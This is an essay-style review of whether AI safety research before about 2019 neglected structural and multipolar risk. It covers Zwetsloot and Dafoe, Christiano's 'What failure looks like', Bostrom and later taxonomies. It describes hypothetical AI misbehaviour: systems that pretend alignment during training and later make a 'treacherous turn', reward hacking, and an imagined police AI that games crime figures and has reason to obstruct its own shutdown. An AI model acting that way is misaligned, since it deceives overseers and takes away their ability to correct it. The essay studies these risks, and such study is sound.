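# Did early AI safety work neglect structural and multipolar risk? The testimony of researchers around 2019

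## What do structural and multipolar risk mean, and what did AI safety look like before 2019?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A neighbouring field, AI governance, studies how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers from these two fields wrote that their colleagues had too narrow a picture of the danger. The usual story was of one AI system going wrong, or one careless or malicious person getting hold of it. Researchers gave much less thought to competition between developers, the institutions around them and the combined effect of many AI systems.

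Most of this testimony comes from four texts. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (February 2019), the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse miss the harm that arises from incentives. Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described how people might lose control of the future through many small steps rather than one sudden takeover. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (June 2020), Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila wrote that technical safety research had mostly studied one person who hands a task to one AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March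 2021), Critch told stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause.

### The lone AI

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave in accordance with somebody's values. Critch and Krueger leave open whether those values belong to a person, an institution, or humanity as a whole. The people an AI acts for are its principals. The term comes from economics, where a principal hires an agent and then has trouble making sure the agent does the job. Handing over the job is called delegation. Alignment has a fairly clear meaning when there is one principal, but when several principals disagree, an AI can be well aligned with one of them and a threat to the rest.

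The picture the critics had in mind owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It begins with a seed AI, a system that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so its abilities may quickly surpass those of its makers in what Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion. The result is a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. If no rival is close behind, it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, and it can use that lead to stop anyone from catching up.

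Whether this ends badly depends on the system's goal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduces the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so we can't assume that a very capable system will adopt human values by itself. Almost any fixed goal also gives the system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, though humanity has one advantage, which is that it moves first.

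On this argument, safety depends almost entirely on someone giving one machine the right goal before the intelligence explosion begins. Who else is building AI, and how the builders treat one another, matters mostly because it affects how carefully that machine's developers work.

By 2019 the common picture of AI risk had become cruder. Christiano described the "stereotyped image" as a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice, since an AI with an indifferent goal and enough power would be dangerous. Christiano was therefore partly arguing against a caricature. Christiano used that word too, and conceded that the caricature would become more accurate if AI progress were fast enough. Critch and Krueger objected instead to using superintelligence as the starting point. A system might threaten humanity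 with only a few of the abilities in Bostrom's definition, for instance by copying itself and using up resources faster than people could respond, much as a virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it.

### One power, several powers, and the pressures on them

If the lone AI wins, it becomes a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top level. The agency can block any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) points out that a democratic world republic would also qualify, as would a civilisation whose members had all come to hold the same values. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. The drawback is that if a singleton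 goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

A multipolar scenario has no such agency. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, define it as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and note that Bostrom's book covers it too. Read strictly, their definition is broad enough to include the Middle Ages. Critch uses the term for a world with several AI-enabled superpowers. His usage is closer to the dispute, which concerns worlds where several powerful AIs, or actors equipped with them, coexist and none controls the rest. Such a world is not harmful by definition. *The Polarity Problem*, a later paper, even makes the case that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer for humanity than unipolar ones.

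Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and institutions around AI, or from AI's effect on them, and that no single faulty system or malicious user can fully explain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe in effect test for it by asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would remove the danger. A more patient engineer may prevent an accident, and a criminal without access to the technology cannot misuse it, but when the risk is structural, changing one agent's behaviour leaves it roughly the same.

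Structural and multipolar risk are different, though people often mention them together. Two cases show the difference. In the first, two firms write driving software, and most buyers will go to whichever delivers first. Each firm needs six more months of testing to find a fault that will kill people, and both skip it. If the manager of one firm insisted on the testing, that firm would lose its customers, and the other firm's untested software would still go on the road. When a car eventually misreads a junction and crashes, the flaw in its software does not explain why nobody looked for it. The risk is structural because it comes from the competition between the firms, and it arises here without powerful AI.

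For the other case, suppose that two states each build a superintelligence and each design team makes a mistake in the objective. Both AIs escape their makers' control, neither can overpower the other, and the war between them kills everyone in the way. This scenario is multipolar on any definition, but two engineering errors may be enough to explain it. If both teams had got the objective right, neither AI would have been fighting for its own ends, so the sensible remedy is better work on preventing accidents.

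"Structural" describes a cause of risk, while "multipolar" describes how power is distributed. A race between laboratories can still end in a singleton, a world controlled by a single power. For example, competition could lead one laboratory to switch on a superintelligence before anyone has checked its objective, and that system could then take control. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's whole argument and still worry about structural causes.

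The border between structural risk and accident is less clear. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. The two software firms are an awkward fit for that usage, because the managers skipped the tests and could be blamed for it. The definition above depends only on whether one agent's failure is enough to account for the harm, not on whether anyone is to blame.

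### Accidents and misuse, 2016 to 2018

Two publications show what safety researchers were working on just before the complaints began. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. The group, which included Christiano, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system, a program that improves with data or experience. They set out five research problems they considered ready for experiments and sorted them by where the design goes wrong.

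Most of the examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designer may have given it the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective doesn't mention vases. This is a negative side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Sometimes the designer knows what the robot should do but cannot check its behavior often enough, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones, but it cannot ask about every object. The other two problems come from learning. A robot that experiments with mopping must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and one that learned to clean factory floors may ruin an office by using the same harsh chemicals.

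Their vase example illustrates their method. The obvious fix is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state sᵢ and its initial state s₀. But the robot would then resist every change in the room, including changes that other people make. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. This requires a definition of "nothing", and suddenly stopping is hardly neutral for a robot carrying a heavy box.

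All of this involves one designer, one objective and one system. Amodei and colleagues briefly consider outsiders when they treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on third parties, and suggest that an AI should understand the interests of everyone its actions affect. They also list "abuse" and "policy", by which they mean the economic and social consequences of machine learning, among neighbouring topics. They call research on these topics urgent and promising but limit their own paper to accidents.

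*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published in February 2018, was devoted to the abuse of AI. The report had 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and several policy organisations, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which somebody uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another party's security.

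They argued mainly that AI reduces the labour an attack requires. A criminal who wants to trick a particular person out of a password must study that person and write a convincing message, which limits the number of victims. If AI does this work, the criminal can target many people with personalised messages. They also described similar changes in physical security, where AI could steer a swarm of thousands of small drones that no human crew could direct, and in political security, where it makes surveillance, tailored propaganda and fake video easier. They recommended borrowing practices from computer security, assessing the risk of sensitive research before publishing it, and teaching researchers to take responsibility for how others might use their work.

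Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment from their report. They also excluded threats that come from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons keep getting faster. They called these threats real, important and urgent. Dafoe was one of the report's 26 authors. So a year before Dafoe and Zwetsloot published their article, a prominent report had described structural risk without using the term, and had put it outside its scope.

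### Three things "neglect" could mean

That exclusion is a good reason to be careful with the word "neglect". A gap in ideas would mean that nobody had stated the point, so one clear statement in print before 2019 is enough to refute it. The 2018 report is such a statement about races on safety. Not every witness claims a gap in ideas. Christiano notes in a parenthesis that none of the concerns in the post are novel.

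People may also have stated the point while few worked on it. That would be a gap in research, which one can find by counting papers, research agendas, posts and grants. Critch and Krueger write that much of the technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk was primarily about one person and one system. A reader can check this claim by counting, and they name the agendas they compared, including *Concrete Problems*.

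A gap in influence is harder to identify. It occurs when work exists but hasn't changed the field's priorities. A field can have this gap without a gap in ideas if everyone has read the relevant chapter but nobody follows it up. The evidence would be in what newcomers read, what funders paid for, what safety teams at the laboratories worked on, and which scenarios researchers thought likely when surveyed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are describing influence when they write that the division into accidents and misuse had become a prevailing approach, visible in introductory discussions of AI.

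Testimony alone cannot establish a gap in research or in influence, because people who open a new subject nearly always say that others have neglected it. Brundage and colleagues began by saying that malicious use had received too little attention. Amodei and colleagues said that some of their accident problems had received little study. In *AI Governance*, an essay on the value of investing in that field, Dafoe (2020) called it new and relatively neglected. Any of them may have been right, but each had a reason to see a gap, so their testimony has to be considered alongside the counts.

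The counts depend on how one defines the field. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion because many of them already spend their careers studying how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them. If they were right, researchers in other disciplines had already done some of the work that AI safety lacked in 2019.

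## What did the accident, misuse and structure taxonomy say was missing?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote for people about to make AI policy. Their article appeared on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. By then, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the US Congress had created a commission on AI and national security. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were pleased that many of these initiatives covered risk, but they worried that officials who thought only about accidents and misuse would consider too few problems and remedies.

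### Behind the last person in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unexpected. Their remedies address that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, so there may have been better chances to intervene earlier.

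Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. In one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that a European government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which left little time to find out what the other side intended. Both authors acknowledge that historians still dispute how much this mattered. If the account is right, the railways helped to cause the war even though they ran as their engineers had planned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

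AI could raise structural risk in several ways, and by 2019 analysts had worked out the nuclear case most clearly. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack, so each needs weapons that an enemy cannot find, such as missiles on submarines. If AI became very good at picking out submarines and mobile launchers from sensor data, a state that feared for its arsenal would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI at all, and the tracking software would have worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not know how plausible this was but thought it deserved careful attention.

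They saw a similar problem in cyber operations. States already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins, and that pressure grows if AI helps attackers more than defenders. In their less dramatic economic examples, AI may favour big companies, make replacing workers more attractive, and reduce the cost of collecting and selling personal data. In each case AI changes the choices people face, and the harm comes from how sensible people respond.

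The environment also influences AI. The taxonomy's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit, and the engineers felt they had to show progress. More engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

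Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can reduce this pressure by imposing the same rules on every firm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the usual obstacle was that regulators lacked money and expertise. No comparable authority exists between countries. They cited Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail but expected the United States to build them if its adversaries gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A better understanding of the accident risk would not change that calculation. An agreement with the adversaries might, and the article ends with precedents such as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

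### Who had neglected structure?

The article is mostly about the policy debate and is not an attack on AI safety research. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that analysts had done "a good job" on accidents and misuse, and they want to add a structural perspective. Their examples of the two-part division include comments by scholars and journalists. They mention technical safety researchers only briefly, as people who try to make systems interpretable and robust and who look to engineers for help. They don't discuss superintelligence or accuse Bostrom of anything.

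Zwetsloot and Dafoe are harder on their own profession. Their complaint about research is that social scientists, with some exceptions, mainly in economics, had been slow to pay attention to AI. Their complaint about policy initiatives is that existing work on nuclear stability and cyber conflict, which they drew on and thought AI policy should use, had too little influence. Neither complaint requires that the ideas were new.

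Dafoe extended this criticism in a 2020 essay on AI governance, writing that many analyses of AI risk, "including many from the superintelligence perspective", understand risk mainly as misuse or accidents. The criticism covers classical AI risk writing, since Dafoe names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings as places where the superintelligence perspective is well developed. But Dafoe doesn't list the analyses or say how many there are.

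Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives on AI. The superintelligence perspective focuses on an AI agent vastly more capable than people, and is most useful if progress is very fast. The ecology perspective considers a varied global population of AI systems instead of a single agent, some of them more like services or corporations than agents. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, even mundane versions of which can change how armies fight or who earns what. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts held a view closest to this one.

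Structural risk is easiest to see from the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for all of these. Dafoe also borrows the idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. A policy that reduces smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. Similarly, AI that makes governments less competent or great powers more suspicious of one another could matter as much as the event that directly kills people.

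The perspectives also imply different funding priorities. Someone who expects a machine to improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive strategic advantage should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and help them with safety expertise and a good internal culture. If the danger is spread over many less dramatic scenarios, the field needs people who understand deterrence, labour markets and international institutions. Dafoe was too uncertain to choose between these perspectives, so he recommended a broad portfolio.

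The essay gives some evidence that early AI safety work did not simply neglect structural and multipolar risk. Its account of the superintelligence perspective already includes a race in which developers cut corners on safety. Dafoe adds that if competition can force people to trade safety for performance, it can also force them to trade away privacy, equality or anything else they value. Dafoe calls this value erosion, and credits related ideas to Bostrom in 2004, to the economist Robin Hanson and to Christiano. So Bostrom wrote both the best-known book of the superintelligence perspective and one of the earlier discussions of value erosion. The remaining criticism is about emphasis, and Dafoe offers a plausible explanation that people who worry about extinction prefer the superintelligence perspective because it offers concrete and direct ways for humans to lose all power.

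### One crash, three labels

The Uber crash tests the taxonomy well because it seems to belong in all three classes. It was an accident, since nobody wanted the car to hit anyone. The pressure on the engineers makes it structural. Whether it was also misuse depends on the definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as using AI in an unethical manner, and treat malice as only the clearest case. Switching off a safety system to impress the boss and then sending the car onto public roads could well qualify under that definition, but not under one that requires a harmful aim.

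The crash less obviously meets their test for structure, which is that changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. If the engineers had left the brake enabled, the pedestrian would probably have survived. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can reply that their test concerns the level of risk, and that a more careful team under the same pressure might have been replaced or might have skipped a different safety measure later. That reply is fair, but it is a guess about Uber, and they offer no evidence that competitors had also disabled their brakes.

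The crash also looks much less structural if the agents are firms rather than individual engineers. An engineer could do little about the threat to close the unit. Uber could have removed much of the pressure by telling the unit that its survival didn't depend on a smooth demonstration, although the company would still have had competitors. The crash supports the claim that incentives help to cause accidents, but it is weaker evidence that structural risk is a separate class. The nuclear case is better evidence for that, because the AI works as intended and everyone may be acting defensively.

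### A third kind of risk or a different kind of explanation?

The 2019 article mostly refers to a structural "perspective", but its title lists structure alongside accidents and misuse, and other writers soon used it as a third class of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as risks that organisations need to manage, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third.

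Sam Clarke and Whittlestone tried to undo this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They had become confused about which risks counted as structural, since a developer's incentive to skimp on safety can help cause an ordinary accident. They concluded that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural, but one can still ask how important incentives are to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it.

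Whittlestone and Clarke kept two narrower groups, which correspond to the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and the second is risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, a researcher may publish a language model to build a reputation, and a propagandist may then use it to spread misinformation. Whittlestone and Clarke call this misuse with a structural cause. They also found cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence, including Christiano's story of a gradual loss of control.

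Under their post, one commenter objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, because the engineers must have realised they were probably making the car less safe. Another comment was that the structural category is mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and it is enough to remember all three. Someone else proposed the law's gradations, which run from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. These would describe the Uber engineers better than "accident" or "misuse" does, but they are of little use for the nuclear case, because they grade a person's state of mind, and a reasonable state of mind can still lead to war.

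Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) also discusses the gap between accident and misuse. One reader took Krueger to mean that negligent but unintended events might account for most of the probability of an existential catastrophe. If so, the old division is least clear about the most likely kind of catastrophe.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, drew a sharp boundary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into four classes. In misuse, the user wants to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, and in a mistake, it causes harm without realising it. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This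 definition would probably exclude the Uber crash, since one decision about a brake could have prevented it. It also misses the role of competition whenever competition causes harm through somebody's bad decision.

The same document then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Its reasons are that structural risks are a much bigger category, that each may need its own solution, and that an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. These reasons are sensible for a technical plan, and the document says some of the technical work will also help with structural risks. But they also suggest how a risk can remain neglected after it has been named.

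Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, made the concept much broader, defining structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Kilian sorts these risks into three categories by what comes first. In one, the structure is the earlier cause, as when a race leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. In another, the AI is the earlier cause, as when a recommendation algorithm changes what people believe or an AI system helps someone design a biological weapon. The third is feedback loops, in which companies release products sooner to keep up with one another, while governments invest more because they distrust their rivals, and the investment speeds up the companies.

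The loops are a useful addition because the 2019 article treats the two directions of influence separately, while Kilian explains how they can reinforce each other. For instance, American restrictions on advanced chips grew out of distrust of China and, according to Kilian, also accelerated China's efforts to make its own. But the concept has become too wide to serve as a class of risk. It includes designing a biological weapon, which is misuse on any ordinary definition, so it cannot be a separate class from misuse. Kilian calls sorting these risks "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and accepts that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective.

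Clarke and Whittlestone seem to be right that structure is usually a level of explanation, though, as they allow, a few harms have hardly any other explanation. The complaint that researchers neglected structure could therefore mean two things. If it is about those few harms, the test is whether work on subjects such as nuclear stability was missing. If it is about explanation, the test is whether research on accidents considered why developers take risks. A field could do well on one test and badly on the other.

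### Where the official classification puts competition

The most prominent official classification has no category for structural risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, the scenario in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

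"Systemic" is narrower than "structural". In the report it means risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The chapter discusses two of them, effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices. These belong to one half of the 2019 scheme, the effect of AI on its environment. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever their cause.

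The chapter on managing risk covers the other half, the effect of the environment on AI. In it, Bengio and colleagues discuss competition as a market failure. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who are neither its customers nor its owners. Governments may face the same choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. So the report treats competition as a reason why other risks are hard to control, much as Clarke and Whittlestone recommended. This makes sense because pressure to release early can make both fraud and malfunctions more likely. The arrangement works less well for the nuclear example, in which nothing malfunctions and nobody has malicious aims. No heading in the chapter on risks covers that case.

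Complaints of neglect have still continued. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) says that warnings about AI have focused almost exclusively on systems becoming too powerful, autonomous or misaligned. It argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster without negligence or malice. "Almost exclusively" is hard to defend, because an international report had given several pages to competition and institutions seven months earlier. But the paper's concern, slow drift inside one organisation, does differ from a race between several.

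### A safety promise that depended on competitors

In a well-documented case in 2026, competition affected a safety decision. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that commitment.

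Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on several developers. If a careful developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

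This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Anthropic argues that its own restraint would leave the risk about the same or even increase it. But a company in a race benefits from this argument, so its word alone is not enough evidence. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The case shows that the expectation of competition changed a promise, but not that competition has caused harm yet.

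The value of the promise is also disputable. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that the old policy had an escape clause. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive.

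Even so, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of the constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

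The pressure extends beyond Anthropic. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills 2026) reported in September that industry insiders thought the race between laboratories, companies and countries might be incompatible with safety. That may be too fatalistic. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew much the same lesson from the Uber crash, that the remedy was a rule every firm would have to follow.

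## Did Christiano's stories of gradual failure describe a neglected risk?

A rule that binds every firm works best when the firms know how to make their machines safe and lack only the incentive. Christiano worried about a world in which they don't know how. *What failure looks like* appeared on LessWrong on 17 March 2019, a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Christiano assumes that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building an AI that tries to do what its operators want, and that companies and governments use AI everywhere anyway because it is useful. He then tells two stories about how this ends, without a formal model or numbers.

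### Getting what you measure

The first story depends on the idea that trial and error works only when results can be measured soon. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether he has decided well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to make measurable goals much easier to reach and to help less with other goals. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and AI would strengthen that tendency.

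People will respond by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit is a proxy for value to customers. For the police, the proxies are the number of complaints and the public's reported sense of security. Christiano gives only the beginning and end of the police example, but the steps between are easy to imagine.

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its police and trains it to reduce reported crime. At first the system sends patrols to the streets where burglars are active, and both crime and reported crime fall. After a few years the easy improvements run out, and the system finds that a longer form for reporting thefts also lowers the figure. Officials notice, shorten the form and start checking the figure against a survey of residents. Each correction like this removes only the tricks that officials can spot, so the ones that remain are harder to see.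 For example, the system may learn which residents give up after one unhelpful phone call, or that survey answers improve when the local news carries fewer stories about crime.

Eventually people can't keep up with the checking, so the city buys a second AI to audit the first. The obvious way to score the auditor is by how convincing officials find its reports. By now nobody in city hall knows whether the streets are safe. A mayor who suspects the worst and wants to switch the system off must explain to voters who feel safe why reported crime will jump next month. The system, if it can plan that far, has a reason to obstruct the mayor, since being switched off would ruin its score. The mayor now has little say over the police, despite still holding office.

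American police departments have been through the early part of the gradual failure Christiano describes, without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that tracks crime and police activity and influences officers' promotion and pay. Cities became much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crime to improve their figures. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures are rough because Clarke took them from a podcast.

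People eventually caught the officers who tampered with the numbers, but Clarke fears that tampering by machine learning systems would be harder to catch because such systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that these systems are easier to interpret than humans are, so the worry applies mainly when one system replaces a whole institution, as happens in the imaginary city.

In Christiano's story the same thing happens in companies, legislatures and investment funds, and there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether life is improving. Some states may try to stop, but they fall behind economically and militarily. In the end, human values are only one of many influences on the future.

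### Systems that seek influence

In the second story, training produces systems with the wrong goals. Machine learning tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies may have goals of their own and understand their situation. Christiano later gave the example of a competent policy whose long-run goal is paperclips. It can work out that scoring well in training will help it get paperclips, so it scores well and training keeps it. Developers therefore can't use the score to tell this system from one that shares their aims.

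Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, while the developers' intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that such systems would be common. But training changes a policy a little at a time, so the policy might arrive at roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to pretend. Testing helps only while the testers understand more than the system they are testing. Once they don't, a test for good behaviour mostly rewards systems for looking good. If the testers are AI systems too, they may start to seek influence themselves.

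For a long time these systems behave well, because that is how they gain responsibility. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with its money. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into acting. Meanwhile society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on the systems no longer gain by behaving well. A war or a serious cyberattack knocks out a few systems. Their failure pushes others into conditions they never met in training, and frightened people make it worse. The failure might also be quiet, and generals could give an order only to find that the automated army ignores it.

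In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned why so many separate systems would turn at once. Ngo pointed out that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. The world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but hardly anyone expects them to. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that in China's warlord era many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. Ngo later reread the post, found its description of the cascade too vague to show what the automated systems would be doing, and thought the scenario less likely than before. The complaint is fair, because Christiano doesn't explain which systems would have to fail, or how closely they would have to cooperate, before recovery became impossible.

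The failure is also less gradual than many readers thought. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that the post misled people, including a journalist at Vox, into imagining that AI would take over without armies. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. Even after the slow first story, he expected a robot takeover to follow soon, perhaps within about a year. The post concentrates on the slow part because that is the last chance to prevent the outcome.

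### A quarrel with a picture

Christiano begins by forecasting that failure will probably not look like the stereotyped image of a malicious AI. He says nothing there about what researchers have or haven't studied. He doesn't criticise any research agenda in the post or ask for more work on competition or institutions. He also remarks that none of the concerns is new, which would fit badly with a complaint that the field had missed something.

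Wei Dai listed other ways for things to go wrong, such as propaganda so effective that it makes everyone more or less insane. Christiano replied in the comments that his post covered only failures of intent alignment. He had described something close to business as usual so that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or very fast progress. Thinking an intelligence explosion far-fetched is therefore not enough reason to dismiss his stories.

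Christiano came closest to criticizing the field in a reply to Shulman, which said that much discussion of AI safety is about how to give an AI an objective that ensures it won't kill everyone. Christiano thought this was not the important part of choosing an objective, and that concentrating on it made people optimistic about obviously inadequate solutions. So Christiano thought colleagues underrated a harder part of alignment, whereas critics elsewhere accused them of thinking about alignment too much.

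The second story contained little that earlier work had missed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, matched it step by step with Bostrom's account, in which an AI prepares in secret, behaves well while it is weak, and then makes a "treacherous turn" and takes over. Ben Pace, who summarised the post and its discussion in 2020, called it "the classic Bostromian scenario". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists Christiano's post alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky as statements of the same general worry. Christiano changed the scenario by spreading the turn over many systems in a society that already depends on them.

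It is harder to say whether the first story described a neglected risk. Clarke originally thought, as Ngo did, that it was about narrow systems with no real goals of their own. Clarke withdrew that reading in a later comment, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, and concluded that both stories are a more nuanced version of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's old concern, and that this version also makes sense if AI improves slowly. But in the first story, a system learns to produce high ratings instead of learning to help, and Clarke added that people had discussed this failure much less than the treacherous turn.

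That is testimony to a narrow gap in research. Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, had already listed reward hacking and scalable oversight as open problems in 2016. The imaginary police system has both problems, since it games its score and officials can't check its work often or closely enough to stop it.

### An economist's objection

Hanson replied within a month. For years he had disputed Yudkowsky's fear that a small, obscure AI might improve itself and take over the world in a weekend, arguing that most innovation has been incremental and spread across many places. Now people kept telling him that they worried less about this but had new concerns that were just as serious. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson took Christiano's post as an example of these concerns and answered it using principal-agent economics.

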